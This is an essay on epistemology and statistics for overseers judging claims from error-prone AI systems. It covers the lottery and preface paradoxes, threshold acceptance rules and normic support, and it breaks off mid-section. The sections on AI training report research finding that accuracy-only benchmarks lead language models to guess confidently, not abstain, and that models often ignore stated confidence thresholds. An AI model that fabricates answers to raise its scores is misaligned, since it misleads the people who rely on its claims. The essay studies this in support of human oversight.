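# When to accept an AI system's claims, given that any of them may be wrong

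## Accepting claims from a source known to make mistakes

An AI system can write a research brief, audit a set of accounts or summarise a thousand medical papers in less time than a person needs to check one page of the result. An overseer, such as an editor, a hospital committee or the engineer who signs off a design, then has to decide whether people may rely on each claim. Most of the claims are true, but a few are false and read just like the rest. The overseer would lose a great deal of good information by rejecting them all, and would sooner or later act on a false claim by accepting them all.

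When to accept claims from a source known to make mistakes is mainly a question for epistemology, the study of knowledge and reasonable belief, with some help from statistics. Much of the thinking on it predates modern AI. Philosophers have argued since about 1960 over lottery tickets and the prefaces of scholarly books, and nearly the same problems arise when someone has to judge a long list of statements from a mostly reliable machine.

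### The 200-claim report

Suppose an AI system writes a report on a company whose shares a pension fund may buy. The report makes 200 claims about revenue figures, dates of lawsuits and names of suppliers, and none of them depends on another. The overseer knows from long experience with similar reports that 99 claims in 100 are true, but cannot tell by looking which ones are false.

On average such a report contains 200 × 0.01 = 2 false claims. If the errors are independent, so that the falsity of one claim makes no other claim more or less likely to be false, the chance that all 200 are true is 0.99 multiplied by itself 200 times:

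0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.134

About 87% of such reports contain at least one false claim. Exactly one appears in 27% of reports, two in another 27%, three in 18%, and four or more in 14%. A report needs only 69 claims to be more likely than not to contain a false one.

So the same system has a claim-level error rate of 1% (the share of claims that are false) and a report-level error rate of 87% (the share of reports with at least one false claim). Someone could truthfully quote either figure as the system's error rate.

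The 13% chance of a flawless report depends heavily on errors being independent, but the average of two false claims per report doesn't depend on it at all. Suppose a system reads the wrong company's accounts in one report out of every hundred, gets all 200 claims in that report wrong, and otherwise makes no mistakes. Its claims are 99% accurate, and 99% of its reports are flawless. A system with exactly two false claims in every report is also 99% accurate, but none of its reports are flawless. Real systems fall somewhere between these two. Independence is assumed to simplify the arithmetic, so an overseer has to test it before trusting the 13%.

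### Credence, belief and acceptance

When people say they "believe" a report, they may mean any of three things. One is a credence, a degree of confidence in a claim, which philosophers usually measure as a probability from 0 to 1. Titelbaum, in *Beliefs and Degrees of Belief*, uses "degree of belief", "degree of confidence" and "credence" for the same attitude. Konstantin Genin traces the use of probabilities to model it back at least to Pascal, though some disagree with the approach. John Maynard Keynes thought that people can sometimes rank their confidence in two claims without putting numbers on it, and sometimes cannot even rank them. An overseer who has a record of a thousand checked claims can base a credence on it. Keynes's description probably fits better when the system faces a kind of question it has never faced before.

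Most philosophers treat belief, in the plain sense, as all or nothing, but how it connects with credence is in dispute. Douven, in *Lotteries, Knowledge, and Rational Belief*, reports no consensus on the exact link. The one point nobody contests is that it would be unreasonable to believe something while thinking its opposite more likely. L. Jonathan Cohen defined belief in 1992 as a disposition to feel that a claim is true when one considers it. Dellsén quotes Cohen's definitions in full in *Deductive Cogency, Understanding, and Acceptance*.

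Cohen defined belief this way to contrast it with acceptance. To accept a claim, in his sense, is to adopt a policy of using it as a premise when deciding what to do or think in a particular context. One can hold to this policy whether or not the claim feels true. In Dellsén's example, a defence lawyer accepts that her client is innocent for the purposes of her legal work, though she might not have accepted it when deciding whether to take the case. A scholar can likewise present a paper whose thesis she doubts. Dellsén recalls a footnote in "The Extended Mind", published in 1998 by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, which explained that they had listed their names in order of degree of belief in the paper's central thesis.

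Bratman (1992, reprinted in Bratman 1999) came to much the same notion by studying planning in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*. He starts with agents who have limited resources and need to coordinate with others and with their own later selves. They cannot reopen every question each time it becomes relevant, so they take some things for granted, and what they can reasonably take for granted depends on the setting. Paglieri's *Acceptance as Conditional Disposition* quotes several of Bratman's cases. In one, a man planning a building project has a range of estimates from each contractor. To decide whether he can afford the whole job at once, he takes for granted that every cost will be at the top of its range. He would reason differently if offered a bet on the actual total. In another case, a man's close friend is accused of a terrible crime on strong evidence. The man takes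 his friend's innocence for granted when deciding whom to invite to dinner, but would think it wrong to do so on a jury.

Bratman sorted the pressures behind such cases into five kinds: the wish to simplify one's reasoning, errors that are worse in one direction than the other, the needs of cooperation, ties to particular people, and the need for an assumption before some planning can start. The builder's case, where one error is worse than its opposite, applies almost unchanged to oversight. A fund manager may take the highest of an AI system's estimates of a company's debts as given while thinking the true figure is probably lower. Conversely, the manager may feel quite sure of the date the system gives for a lawsuit and use it in an internal note, but refuse to put it in a court filing until somebody has looked it up.

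Overseers need the notion of acceptance rather than belief because nobody can believe or stop believing at will. A rule telling staff what to believe would therefore be useless. But staff can follow a rule that no dose from an AI-written summary goes into the ward's table until a pharmacist has confirmed it, and others can check whether they did. Many overseers are also committees or agencies. A committee probably does not feel anything to be true, but it can adopt a policy, limit it to a purpose and withdraw it later.

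Paglieri doubts that acceptance is a separate attitude. On his account, the builder believes that very high costs are unlikely but possible, badly wants to avoid ruin, and acts on that belief and that wish together. Paglieri argues that saying the builder also "accepts" the top estimates explains nothing further. The same analysis fits the accused friend, since the host's beliefs stay the same between the dinner and the jury room and only his aims change. This may well be right about the builder's psychology, but it makes little difference to an overseer, who has to decide which policies to adopt toward a machine's claims, whatever mixture of beliefs and aims lies behind those policies. Paglieri's analysis is still a useful reminder that a decision to accept always depends on aims and costs, and that two careful overseers with the same credence can properly decide differently.

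### What acceptance brings with it

People accept claims as premises to draw conclusions from them. An overseer who accepts a claim therefore commits to at least some of what follows from it, and the main question is how much.

An overseer who may accept a claim may also accept anything that follows deductively from that claim alone. For example, an overseer who may accept that the company's revenue rose by 12% last year may accept that it rose. This principle, which philosophers call closure under deduction from a single premise, is nearly beyond dispute. Henry Kyburg, who treated acceptance as a commitment to a statement and its consequences, gave a probabilistic argument for it in *Rational Belief* (1983). The conclusion is true in every circumstance in which the premise is true, so it is at least as probable as the premise.

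Under conjunction closure, a more demanding principle, anyone who may accept each of several claims may accept all of them together as one claim. People reason this way without noticing, as when they accept that the lawsuit began in March and that the supplier left in April, and conclude that both things happened. But each claim added to the conjunction is another way for the whole to be false. In Dellsén's example, a person accepts any claim with a probability above 0.9 and gives each of two independent claims a probability of 0.94. Their conjunction has a probability of 0.94 × 0.94, or about 0.88, which is below the threshold. The logician David Makinson (2012) states the general result in *Logical Questions behind the Lottery and Preface Paradoxes*. When acceptance means having a probability above a fixed threshold, deduction from a single premise is safe, but joining separate conclusions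 is not.

The two principles are easy to confuse because an argument from several premises looks like plain deduction. Suppose 200 claims in a report are the line items of a budget, and the overseer accepts each one and then accepts the total. The addition is correct, but it guarantees the total only if all 200 items are right, and accepting the items one at a time does not amount to accepting that they are all right. Kyburg concluded that, in general, a deduction from several premises commits a person to its conclusion only when that person accepts the conjunction of the premises, not just each premise separately.

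Giving up conjunction closure would undermine criticism by argument, which depends on people not being able to disown what their claims jointly entail. Dellsén describes an author whose critic proves that several claims in her book together entail something she rejects. It would be outrageous for her to reply that she stands by every one of the claims but that what they jointly entail is no concern of hers. Cohen thought that anyone who accepts a set of claims also accepts what the set entails. As Dellsén points out, this forced him to deny that an author can rationally admit to mistakes in her own book. Replacing belief with acceptance therefore doesn't remove the difficulty, and may make it more pressing, because people combine the claims they accept as premises.

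### The lottery and the preface

Two paradoxes give the difficulty its standard form. Kyburg presented the first at a meeting in 1959 and printed it in the middle of a 1961 book, *Probability and the Logic of Rational Belief*, which according to Makinson had no index to help anyone find it. It consists of three principles that cannot all hold:

- A claim is acceptable if and only if its probability exceeds some fixed level short of 1.
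- Whoever may accept each of several claims may accept their conjunction.
- A contradiction is never acceptable.

In a fair lottery with a million tickets and one prize, the probability that ticket 1 will lose is 0.999999. If the level for acceptance is 0.99, the first principle makes that claim acceptable, along with the same claim about every other ticket. The second principle then makes the conjunction of the million claims acceptable, which amounts to the claim that no ticket will win. But some ticket is certain to win, so that claim is acceptable too. Conjoining the two gives a contradiction, which the third principle rules out. A stricter level doesn't solve the problem, because a bigger lottery produces the same contradiction at any level short of certainty. Nor can one accept the claim for some tickets and refuse it for others, because the evidence is the same for all of them. Kyburg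 called such picking and choosing "grotesquely arbitrary". He gave up the second principle. According to Douven, most later philosophers have thought that this gives up too much and have challenged the first principle instead.

The other paradox, which involves no numbers, comes from *The Paradox of the Preface* (Makinson, 1965). Authors customarily take the blame in a preface for any errors that remain, and occasionally they add that there are bound to be some. Makinson had found such a passage in a textbook on the foundations of mathematics. An author like this has checked every statement in the book and may reasonably believe each one. Readers have found mistakes in the author's earlier books, so the author may also reasonably believe that at least one statement in this one is false. But it seems that nobody can reasonably hold a set of beliefs while knowing that they cannot all be true.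 Any two of these three principles are consistent, but all three together are not. Conjunction closure produces a second conflict, since an author who may believe each statement would have to be ready to believe that the book contains no errors.

The 200-claim report shows that one of the two clashes can occur without the other. Suppose the overseer accepts any claim with a probability above 0.95. Each of the 200 claims passes, but the claim that all of them are true has a probability of only 13%, so conjunction closure fails. The claim that at least one is false also falls short, at 87%, so the claims the overseer accepts are still consistent. With 299 or more claims of the same quality, the probability of at least one error exceeds 95%, and the overseer accepts every claim in the report while also accepting that at least one of them is false.

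In some ways an AI-written report is more like the book than the lottery, because it isn't guaranteed to contain an error and each claim may have its own supporting document or calculation. But an overseer who has seen none of that material, and knows only that 99 in 100 claims from this source are true, is in much the same position as someone holding a lottery ticket. Philosophers disagree about whether that kind of evidence is enough to accept a claim, however high the proportion of true claims.

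Kyburg gave another example, in which a carpenter lays boards side by side and judges that the first is the same length as the second, the second the same as the third, and so on down the row. The carpenter then holds the first board against the last and judges that the first is definitely longer. Each of these judgements is acceptable, but together they conflict. The conflict arises from a series of small steps, which people and AI systems also take in any long piece of reasoning.

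An overseer therefore has to decide what makes a single claim acceptable. It could be that the claim is probable enough, that there would have to be an explanation if it were false, or that the overseer is in a position to know it. The overseer also has to decide what they may conclude from many accepted claims taken together.

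## The threshold rule: accept what is probable enough

The simplest rule is to accept a claim if and only if its probability on the evidence exceeds a fixed level. Richard Foley named this the Lockean thesis after John Locke, who thought people should believe things as firmly as their evidence warrants. Carl Hempel in 1962 and Isaac Levi in 1967 had already treated acceptance as a decision that weighs the value of a truth against the risk of an error. Kyburg (2013), in *Probabilistic Inference and Probabilistic Reasoning*, a paper he wrote in the late 1980s, describes Levi's version, which considers how informative a claim is as well as how probable it is, and includes an "index of caution" between 0 and 1. Kyburg preferred a plain cut-off. He thought people need a rule for acceptance because science and engineering rely on unqualified statements. For example, an engineer designing a tool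 takes the strength of a material as given, although the figure could be wrong.

### Deriving the threshold from costs

Suppose an overseer gains G by accepting a true claim, loses L by accepting a false one, and gets 0 by suspending judgement. If the claim has probability p, accepting it yields on average

pG − (1 − p)L

This is greater than 0 exactly when

p > L / (G + L)

Only the ratio of L to G matters. If a false claim costs 99 times what a true one gains, the threshold is 99/100, or 0.99. Here are the thresholds for several ratios, with the average result of accepting one claim from the 200-claim report, where each claim is 99% likely to be true:

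| Loss from a false claim | Accept above | Average result of accepting a 99% claim |
|---|---|---|
| G | 0.5 | gain of 0.98G |
| 9G | 0.9 | gain of 0.9G |
| 99G | 0.99 | 0 |
| 999G | 0.999 | loss of 9G |
| 9,999G | 0.9999 | loss of 99G |

The last row might describe a drug dose. A correct dose in an AI-written summary saves a pharmacist a few minutes of looking it up, while a wrong one could kill a patient. If the hospital rates that harm at 9,999 times the value of the time saved, it should refuse any dose that is only 99% likely to be right. The pension fund's analyst, who wants a supplier's name for an internal note, might rate the harm of an error at only 9 times the benefit and accept the same system's claims. If neither the hospital nor the analyst can tell which claims are more likely to be right, each has to accept all 200 or refuse them all.

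Suspending judgement can also cause a loss. If that loss is D, the threshold falls to (L − D)/(G + L), so with L = 99G and D = 9G it is 0.9. An overseer can often spend resources on a check before deciding, which changes the calculation again. The formula also applies to each claim separately, although the losses from several false claims in one report may not simply add up.

### The argument from accuracy

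Consequences of this kind seem to bear on what to do, and less obviously on what it is reasonable to believe. Dorst, in *Lockeans Maximize Expected Accuracy*, reaches the same formula for someone who cares only about having accurate beliefs. A true belief scores T, which is positive, a false belief scores F, which is negative, and suspended judgement scores 0. Dorst argues that F should be larger in size than T. If F were smaller, a person could score above 0 by believing both that a fair coin will land heads and that it will land tails, since one of the two is bound to be true.

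Anyone who maximises their expected score on these terms believes whatever has a probability above −F/(T − F) and nothing below it. If T is 1 and F is −2, the threshold is 2/3. This is L/(G + L) again, where G is the value of being right (T) and L is the badness of being wrong (−F). Kenny Easwaran proved the theorem first, in a 2016 paper, but wanted to explain credences in terms of beliefs, while Dorst wants to do the reverse.

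The proof needs three assumptions. First, a person's total score is the sum of the scores for their individual beliefs, as in an exam. Second, all true beliefs score alike, and so do all false ones. Third, there is no requirement in advance that the beliefs be consistent or closed under deduction. Together, these assumptions make the bet on a conjunction independent of the bets on its parts. Hempel and Levi began with similar values but required closure, which according to Dorst is the only reason they didn't arrive at the threshold rule.

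Dorst can relax two of the assumptions. If some truths matter more than others, each claim gets its own threshold. If the total score isn't a simple sum, he can still derive a threshold for each claim by assuming that the order in which people consider claims makes no difference to what they should believe. He still doesn't allow closure to be required in advance, because he thinks norms of belief should be derived from accuracy alone. So the theorem is unlikely to persuade anyone who thinks closure is itself a requirement of reason.

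Dorst treats beliefs as best guesses, which raises a further difficulty for overseers. Suppose Steve holds 480 of the 1,000 tickets in a lottery and 520 other people hold one each. Dorst would say he thinks Steve will win, even though Steve will more probably lose. This contradicts the one point that Douven reported as common ground. But Dorst wouldn't use Steve's win as a premise. He reserves that role for what a person is sure of or takes for granted, and accepted claims play that role in oversight. The theorem therefore supports a threshold for what overseers think is true, but the threshold for what they rely on still has to come from the consequences of wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim.

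### The same formula in AI training

Engineers have used the rule for decades. C. K. Chow published a version for recognition systems in 1970, in which the system declines to classify an item when it is too likely to be wrong. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding the rule to the tests that developers use to compare language models. Each question would carry the instruction "Answer only if you are > t confident". A correct answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn 0, and a wrong answer would lose t/(1 − t) points. With G = 1 and L = t/(1 − t), the formula L/(G + L) equals t. The penalty is 9 points for a threshold of 0.9 and 99 points for 0.99.

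They support the change by explaining why models guess. The errors begin in pretraining, when a model learns to predict text. A model that could produce only valid statements could also be used to sort valid statements from invalid ones, so producing them is at least as hard as sorting them. More exactly, the rate of false output is at least about twice the error rate in sorting. Some facts follow no pattern that would help with the sorting. A name doesn't reveal the person's birthday, for example, and if the birthday appeared only once, in an obituary, the model has had one chance to learn it. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no mistakes.

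Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but most tests discourage it. They give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". L and the threshold are then both zero, so any guess with some chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". Developers choose models and training methods partly by such scores, so models keep guessing.

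*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Two OpenAI models were compared. o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong and declined to answer the rest. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy. But if one point were added for each right answer and one subtracted for each wrong answer, o4-mini would score about −56 per hundred questions and GPT-5-mini about −5.

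They also tested four of the strongest models available in February 2026, since replaced by newer ones: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. When the prompt stated the scoring rule, all four abstained more as the threshold rose. But at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, all four scored worse than a model that always abstains. At 0.9, that means fewer than 90% of the answers they chose to give were right. Having the model answer twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed helped. When the prompt offered half credit for abstaining, which creates the same incentive as a one-point penalty for errors, this method raised GPT-5's score on the penalty scale from 0.18 to 0.30. It also cut GPT-5's accuracy on the ordinary test from 49% to 42%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it.

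Smaller models did much worse at following a stated threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 0.75, adding a line that told the model to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by less than one percentage point, when it should have raised it. Moon then told the models how likely a candidate answer was to be correct, so that they didn't have to judge this themselves, and asked whether to give it. On a scale where 1 means following the rule and 0 means ignoring the threshold, they averaged 0.037. A model that abstains often may therefore be responding to the wording of the prompt rather than to the threshold.

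Other 2026 results fall between these two. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) tested a range of models on three sets of questions. The models kept answering almost everything, even when the penalties made abstaining the better choice for most questions. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports a more orderly pattern in one model, Qwen 80B. With no threshold in the prompt, it abstained about half the time when its confidence was 67.5%, and more often when its confidence was lower. Given a threshold, it weighted its own confidence about one and a half times as heavily as the instruction. It was too cautious when its confidence was very low and too ready to answer when its confidence was above 50%.

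Telling a model to "answer only if you are 99% sure" does not set a threshold of 0.99. A penalty for wrong answers gives the model a reason to abstain, but the model still has to learn what to answer and where to abstain, as *Answer or Abstain* (2026) points out. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) also notes that its own scoring rule doesn't ensure that a model knows its true probability of success. It is safer to get a probability for each claim and apply the threshold outside the model.

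### Where the probability comes from

One source for the probability that a claim is true is the system's track record. If someone checks a random sample of its claims, the share that turn out true is an unbiased estimate of its accuracy on further claims of the same kind. *Reliability in Machine Learning*, by Grote, Genin and Sullivan, explains the conditions. The checked cases must not have been used to build or choose the system, or the estimate will be too high. The new cases must also come from the same distribution as the old ones. This condition failed when the virus behind COVID-19 mutated and many of the early symptoms lost their predictive value. It can also fail when a model is used in a different hospital. Some medical models did well in testing because they relied on annotations in the margins of the images, which may be missing elsewhere.

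Even a good record gives only an approximate error rate. Ten errors in a thousand checked claims are consistent with a true error rate anywhere from about 0.5% to 1.8%, so an overseer with a threshold of 0.99 can't tell from that record whether to accept. Kyburg similarly argued that it makes no sense to bet at odds of 1,000 to 1 on a probability if you are only 99% sure of the statistic it comes from. Grave risks call for very high thresholds, which can easily demand more precision than any record an overseer has can provide.

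The model's own stated confidence is another source of probabilities, and it is useful if it is calibrated. Under the strict definition the statistician A. P. Dawid gave in 1982, a weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain, and likewise for every other figure. Language models are often well calibrated after pretraining but become less so in later training, as GPT-4 did on multiple-choice questions. Kalai and colleagues report that in mid-2025 most models had calibration errors above 70% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions. In Moon's small models, stated confidence had little to do with behaviour. The models answered questions only about six percentage points more often when their stated confidence was above the threshold than when it was below.

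Even good calibration would not settle how probable each claim is. Suppose that 160 of the 200 claims in the company report come from published accounts, where the system errs once in 400 claims, and the other 40 concern lawsuits, where it errs once in 25. The expected number of errors is 0.4 + 1.6 = 2, as before. A forecaster who gives every claim a 99% probability of being true is perfectly calibrated, and so is one who gives the claims from accounts 99.75% and the lawsuit claims 96%. They assign different probabilities to all 200 claims, but no test of calibration over whole reports will show that either is wrong.

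The two forecasts lead to different decisions. If the threshold is 0.98, so that L = 49G, an overseer using the first forecast accepts every claim and gains 198G − 98G = 100G on average. With the second forecast, the overseer accepts only the accounting claims and gains 159.6G − 19.6G = 140G on average.

Any claim belongs to many classes with different shares of truths, and its probability depends on which class the overseer uses. Philosophers and statisticians call this the reference-class problem. In *Lottery paradox, DNA evidence and other stories*, Pawitan (2022) imagines a place where 60% of self-employed businessmen cheat on their taxes. Mr John is a self-employed businessman, but he is also a faithful churchgoer, and far fewer than half of churchgoers cheat. The usual advice is to take the narrowest class with enough checked cases, but narrower classes usually have fewer checked cases.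 "Claims about lawsuits in Brazilian labour courts" may describe a claim much better than "claims in company reports", but the overseer may have checked only five claims in the narrower class.

A related problem appeared when Moon applied the threshold outside the model. Moon asked each model in a fresh conversation whether its answer was correct, then adjusted the resulting probabilities to fit questions with known answers. When those questions came from the same pool as the test questions, this method clearly beat the models' own decisions under the "I abstain" instruction at a threshold of 0.5. But when Moon fitted the adjustment to TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and used it on PopQA, a set of short factual questions, the method did worse than the models' own decisions at a threshold of 0.75. An overseer who calibrates a system on last year's company reports and uses it on this year's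 takes the same risk.

### Thresholds that move with the stakes

Under the threshold rule, the fund can accept a supplier's name for an internal note but refuse the same name, on the same evidence, for a court filing. Critics find this odd, because the evidence for a claim doesn't change with how the claim is used. There is also a practical risk that somebody will later copy the name from the note into the filing, believing that the fund has already accepted it.

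Kyburg thought the threshold had to depend on the stakes, and pointed out that statisticians accept this. When they test a hypothesis, they decide in advance how often they are willing to reject a true one, and choose a lower rate when the mistake would be more serious. Dorst finds the same variation in what people ordinarily say they think. He will say that three tosses of a coin will produce at least one head, which has a probability of 0.875. But if a study gave a 0.9 chance that a new particle exists, he would wait for more data.

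Dorst argues that the values of being right and wrong determine the threshold, so a person can't adjust it to suit each belief. Without that constraint, the threshold might rule out nothing. Someone could believe in the particle on Mondays and not on Tuesdays, and claim that the threshold is higher on Tuesdays. An overseer can guard against such adjustments by writing down G and L before seeing the claims.

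A record of an accepted claim should include its probability and the use it was accepted for. The evidence determines the probability, but the threshold depends on the user's situation, so the next reader can't tell from the word "accepted" alone whether the claim is probable enough for them. If the note records that the copied supplier's name had a probability of 0.99 and was accepted for internal use, the lawyer can see that it falls short of a threshold of 0.999 and look the name up.

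### When high probability seems too little

The other objection applies even if the overseer knows the exact probability. A ticket in the million-ticket lottery has a 0.999999 chance of losing, which passes any threshold in ordinary use. Yet many philosophers think its owner should believe only that it will very probably lose, not that it will lose. Courts are similarly reluctant. Pawitan notes that no judge would convict Mr John on the 60% figure, although civil courts decide on the balance of probability. If the figure were enough, the court could convict every self-employed businessman in the place.

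Part of the reluctance may come from the stakes. For most purposes people do accept that their tickets will lose, and Pawitan thinks it would be irrational to plan on buying a big house with the winnings. But people don't throw their tickets away before the draw. If the prize is a million dollars and throwing the ticket away saves effort worth one cent, L is 100 million times G, and the threshold is 0.99999999. Under the rule, the owner should then keep the ticket, which agrees with common sense.

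Dorst rejects the intuition. He points out that people form opinions on bare statistics all the time. A professor who knows only that 90% of students get good grades will tell a new student, "I think you'll find it manageable". It would be strange to say, "The dog is probably outside, but I don't think she is". He suggests that those who ask for more than high probability are describing what it takes to be sure. This is a fair account of the word "think", but it doesn't much help an overseer, who has to decide which claims to use as premises.

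Defenders of the rule can also explain the court's reluctance by pointing to the reference class. The 60% figure leaves out everything else about Mr John, and the state could find out whether he lives in a house he could never have bought on his declared income. Such evidence would change the probability, so a careful judge waits for it. This explanation seems right for Mr John, and for an AI system's claim when the overseer hasn't yet looked at the document behind it. But it doesn't explain the lottery, where the odds are exact, every ticket has the same chance, and no inquiry before the draw would turn up a better reference class. If the owner of a ticket still lacks something needed to accept that it will lose, the missing thing can't be a better estimate of the probability.

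## Normic support: accept what would be false only if something had gone wrong

The philosopher Martin Smith argues in *Justification, Normalcy and Evidential Probability* that someone who believes their lottery ticket will lose lacks evidence that would make an error need explaining. If the ticket wins, nobody has to explain why, since some ticket had to win. But if a newspaper prints the wrong winning number, there must be an explanation, such as a misprint or a misheard phone call.

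Smith's main example, adapted from the philosopher Dana Nelkin, involves two laptops. A woman sets hers to choose its background colour at random each time it starts, with a one-in-a-million chance of red. Otherwise it is blue. She switches it on and, before the screen lights up, walks over to her friend Bruce, whose laptop screen looks blue. According to Smith, she may believe that Bruce's screen is blue, but she may believe only that her own is overwhelmingly likely to be blue. If her battery died before she got back, she would say that she'd never know what colour her screen had been. Yet her own screen is more likely to be blue than Bruce's, because the chance that she is hallucinating or that the lighting is misleading her is surely greater than one in a million.

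No threshold gives this result, since any level low enough to admit the claim about Bruce's screen also admits the claim about hers. A defender of the threshold rule can reply that people are merely in the habit of trusting their eyes. Smith strongly suspects that this reply is wrong, but he isn't certain.

### What "normal" means

Smith's explanation relies on a sense of "normal" in which an event is normal if it needs no special explanation, however often it happens. Roadworks on Tim's route have delayed him so often that he gets home after six on most days. It can still be true that he normally gets home by six, because only his late arrivals need explaining. A win for one particular lottery ticket is very rare but still normal, because it needs no special explanation.

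Smith then ranks possible situations by how normal they are. Evidence E gives normic support to a claim P if P is true in all the most normal situations in which E is true. A situation in which a screen looks blue but is red is less normal than one in which it looks blue and is blue. But when the colour is picked at random, getting red is just as normal as getting blue, so the odds alone never give normic support to "blue", even at a billion to one.

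Conjunction closure follows in two lines:

- If E supports P and E supports Q, then P is true in all the most normal situations in which E holds, and so is Q.
- P and Q are therefore true together in all those situations, so E supports "P and Q".

The same step can be repeated to cover 200 claims. Support also comes in degrees, and is stronger the more abnormal things would have to be for the claim to be false. A conjunction has exactly as much support as its weakest claim, because the least abnormal way for the conjunction to be false is for that claim to be false. Adding a claim therefore lowers the conjunction's normic support only if the new claim has weaker support than all the others, whereas the conjunction's probability can fall with any added claim.

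Smith distinguishes normic support from the familiar advice to believe whatever best explains the evidence, using the example of a golf ball rolling straight at the hole on a calm day. The evidence supports the claim that the ball will drop in, but its dropping in later doesn't explain why it is rolling now. Belkoniene (2019), in *Normalcy, Understanding and the Problem of Statistical Evidence*, argues instead that Smith's own cases favour an account based on explanation.

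### Witnesses and market shares

Courts seem to make the same distinction. In February 1941 a bus forced Betty Smith to swerve into a parked car in Winthrop, Massachusetts. The bus didn't stop and she never got a clear look at it, so she sued Rapid Transit, the only company with a bus line on that street. On the balance of probability she should have won, but she lost, and lost again on appeal. The appeal judge accepted that the "mathematical chances" perhaps favoured her somewhat, but said this was not enough.

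Martin Smith's *When Does Evidence Suffice for Conviction?* compares this case with a tidier one that philosophers invented. Blue-Bus runs 90% of the buses in a town, and one of the town's buses causes some damage. It would seem unjust to hold Blue-Bus liable on its market share alone. Yet a court would hold it liable on the unchallenged word of one eyewitness, although eyewitnesses are probably right less than 90% of the time. The witness would be wrong only if she lied or hallucinated, or if another company's bus carried a Blue-Bus logo, whereas the market share would point to the wrong company if any of the other buses had caused the damage.

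In *More on Normic Support and the Criminal Standard of Proof*, Smith turns this into a test of doubts. Some doubts are passive, meaning that a person can hold them without adding a story about what happened. If 99 of 100 prisoners in a yard attack a guard, the one on trial may just be the hundredth. Other doubts need such a story. A shopper caught with unpaid goods in his bag may be innocent, but only if someone planted them or they fell in when he bumped into a shelf. Normic support rules out passive doubts and leaves the others to be investigated.

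Evidence with a known error rate can still give normic support, unlike the odds against a lottery ticket winning. In *Kaminsky v Hertz* (1980), a Michigan court held Hertz liable for damage caused by a yellow truck with a Hertz logo, on evidence that Hertz owned 90% of such trucks. Commentators often cite this as a verdict based on bare statistics. Smith disagrees because if a truck with the Hertz logo belonged to somebody else, that would need explaining, whatever the percentage.

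### Evidence that the test seems to misjudge

When bare statistics mislead, the error sometimes does call for an explanation. *Statistical Evidence, Normalcy, and the Gatecrasher Paradox* gives an example in which climate change threatens 98% of insects but not the bark beetle. Anyone who hears this will want to know why. But if someone picked an insect at random and it turned out to be a bark beetle, that would need no explanation. Blome-Tillmann concludes that the lottery verdict depends on random picking, and that other statistics can give normic support.

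Normic support can favour the wrong verdict. In Blome-Tillmann's example, 1,000 people attend a bullfight but only 300 have paid, and flyers show that activists organised the gatecrashing. One of those attending is Luis, a 22-year-old political science student. Surveys show that 86% of people his age and 83% of people with his kind of education disapprove of bullfighting. His presence makes sense if he gatecrashed, but if he paid, it needs some further explanation, such as that his sister was fighting that day. The evidence therefore gives normic support to the claim that he gatecrashed, but no court should find against him on that evidence.

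In *Legal Standards of Proof*, Silva considers the reply that if Luis had paid, an explanation would only be harder to find, which doesn't mean that more explanation would be needed. Silva thinks the counterexample survives in a stronger version, in which Luis comes from a family that has gatecrashed bullfights for 15 years and whose faces the guards know. Silva then narrows Smith's test by requiring the support to come from knowledge of what this particular person or device does when working properly. A man whose mother has locked her car thousands of times may conclude that she locked it today. A court may rely on a police officer's eyesight, or on a video camera whose function is to record events accurately, but in Luis's case it knows only what his family does.

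Function in this sense differs from regular behaviour. A heart whooshes whenever it pumps, but a heart that pumped silently would not be defective. Likewise, a lottery machine that draws number 12 isn't broken, although it almost never draws 12. Silva's condition restores the verdicts Smith wanted, but the test now depends on what a thing's function is, which for some things is far from obvious.

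The test may also exclude too much, leaving hardly any evidence of identity. Police sometimes find a suspect only by running DNA from a crime scene through a database. Smith accepts that such a match alone gives no normic support to guilt, because two people may share a profile by chance. Di Bello, in *Proof Paradoxes and Normic Support*, discusses a Tennessee case in which the chance of a coincidental match was at most 1 in 5 billion and the conviction stood. Di Bello argues that fingerprints would also fail the test, because science has never established that they are unique, and that eyewitness identifications would fail because the culprit may happen to look like the defendant.

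Di Bello offers two repairs. One is to ask whether the source would owe people an explanation for a mistake, as a witness would and a statistician would not. The other, which Di Bello prefers, is to count a coincidental match as an explanation and judge support relative to what cross-examination has turned up so far. Smith keeps the original test and maintains that it is more discriminating than Di Bello allows. He also mentions a weaker notion, approximate normic support, which requires only that an error would very probably have a special explanation. A database match has this kind of support, because laboratory mistakes are far more common than coincidences, but the prison yard statistics don't.

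### Recalled dates, quotations and calculations

These philosophers wrote about witnesses, buses and cameras. This section extends their test to the output of AI systems, and someone could accept Smith's account of the courtroom and still reject that extension. Whether it works depends on whether a false claim from such a system is more like a winning lottery ticket or a mistaken witness, which in turn depends on how the system produced the claim.

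Suppose a system states from memory that a small supplier was founded in 1987. There is a good case for treating this date as a lottery ticket. Given what Kalai and colleagues showed about rarely mentioned facts, the date could be wrong without anything having broken. The test is whether an error would need some cause that a correct answer would not, and for a fact the model met once in training it probably wouldn't. Merely having a cause doesn't settle this, since every computer output has one, including the red screen in Smith's library, which appeared because the generator produced that number.

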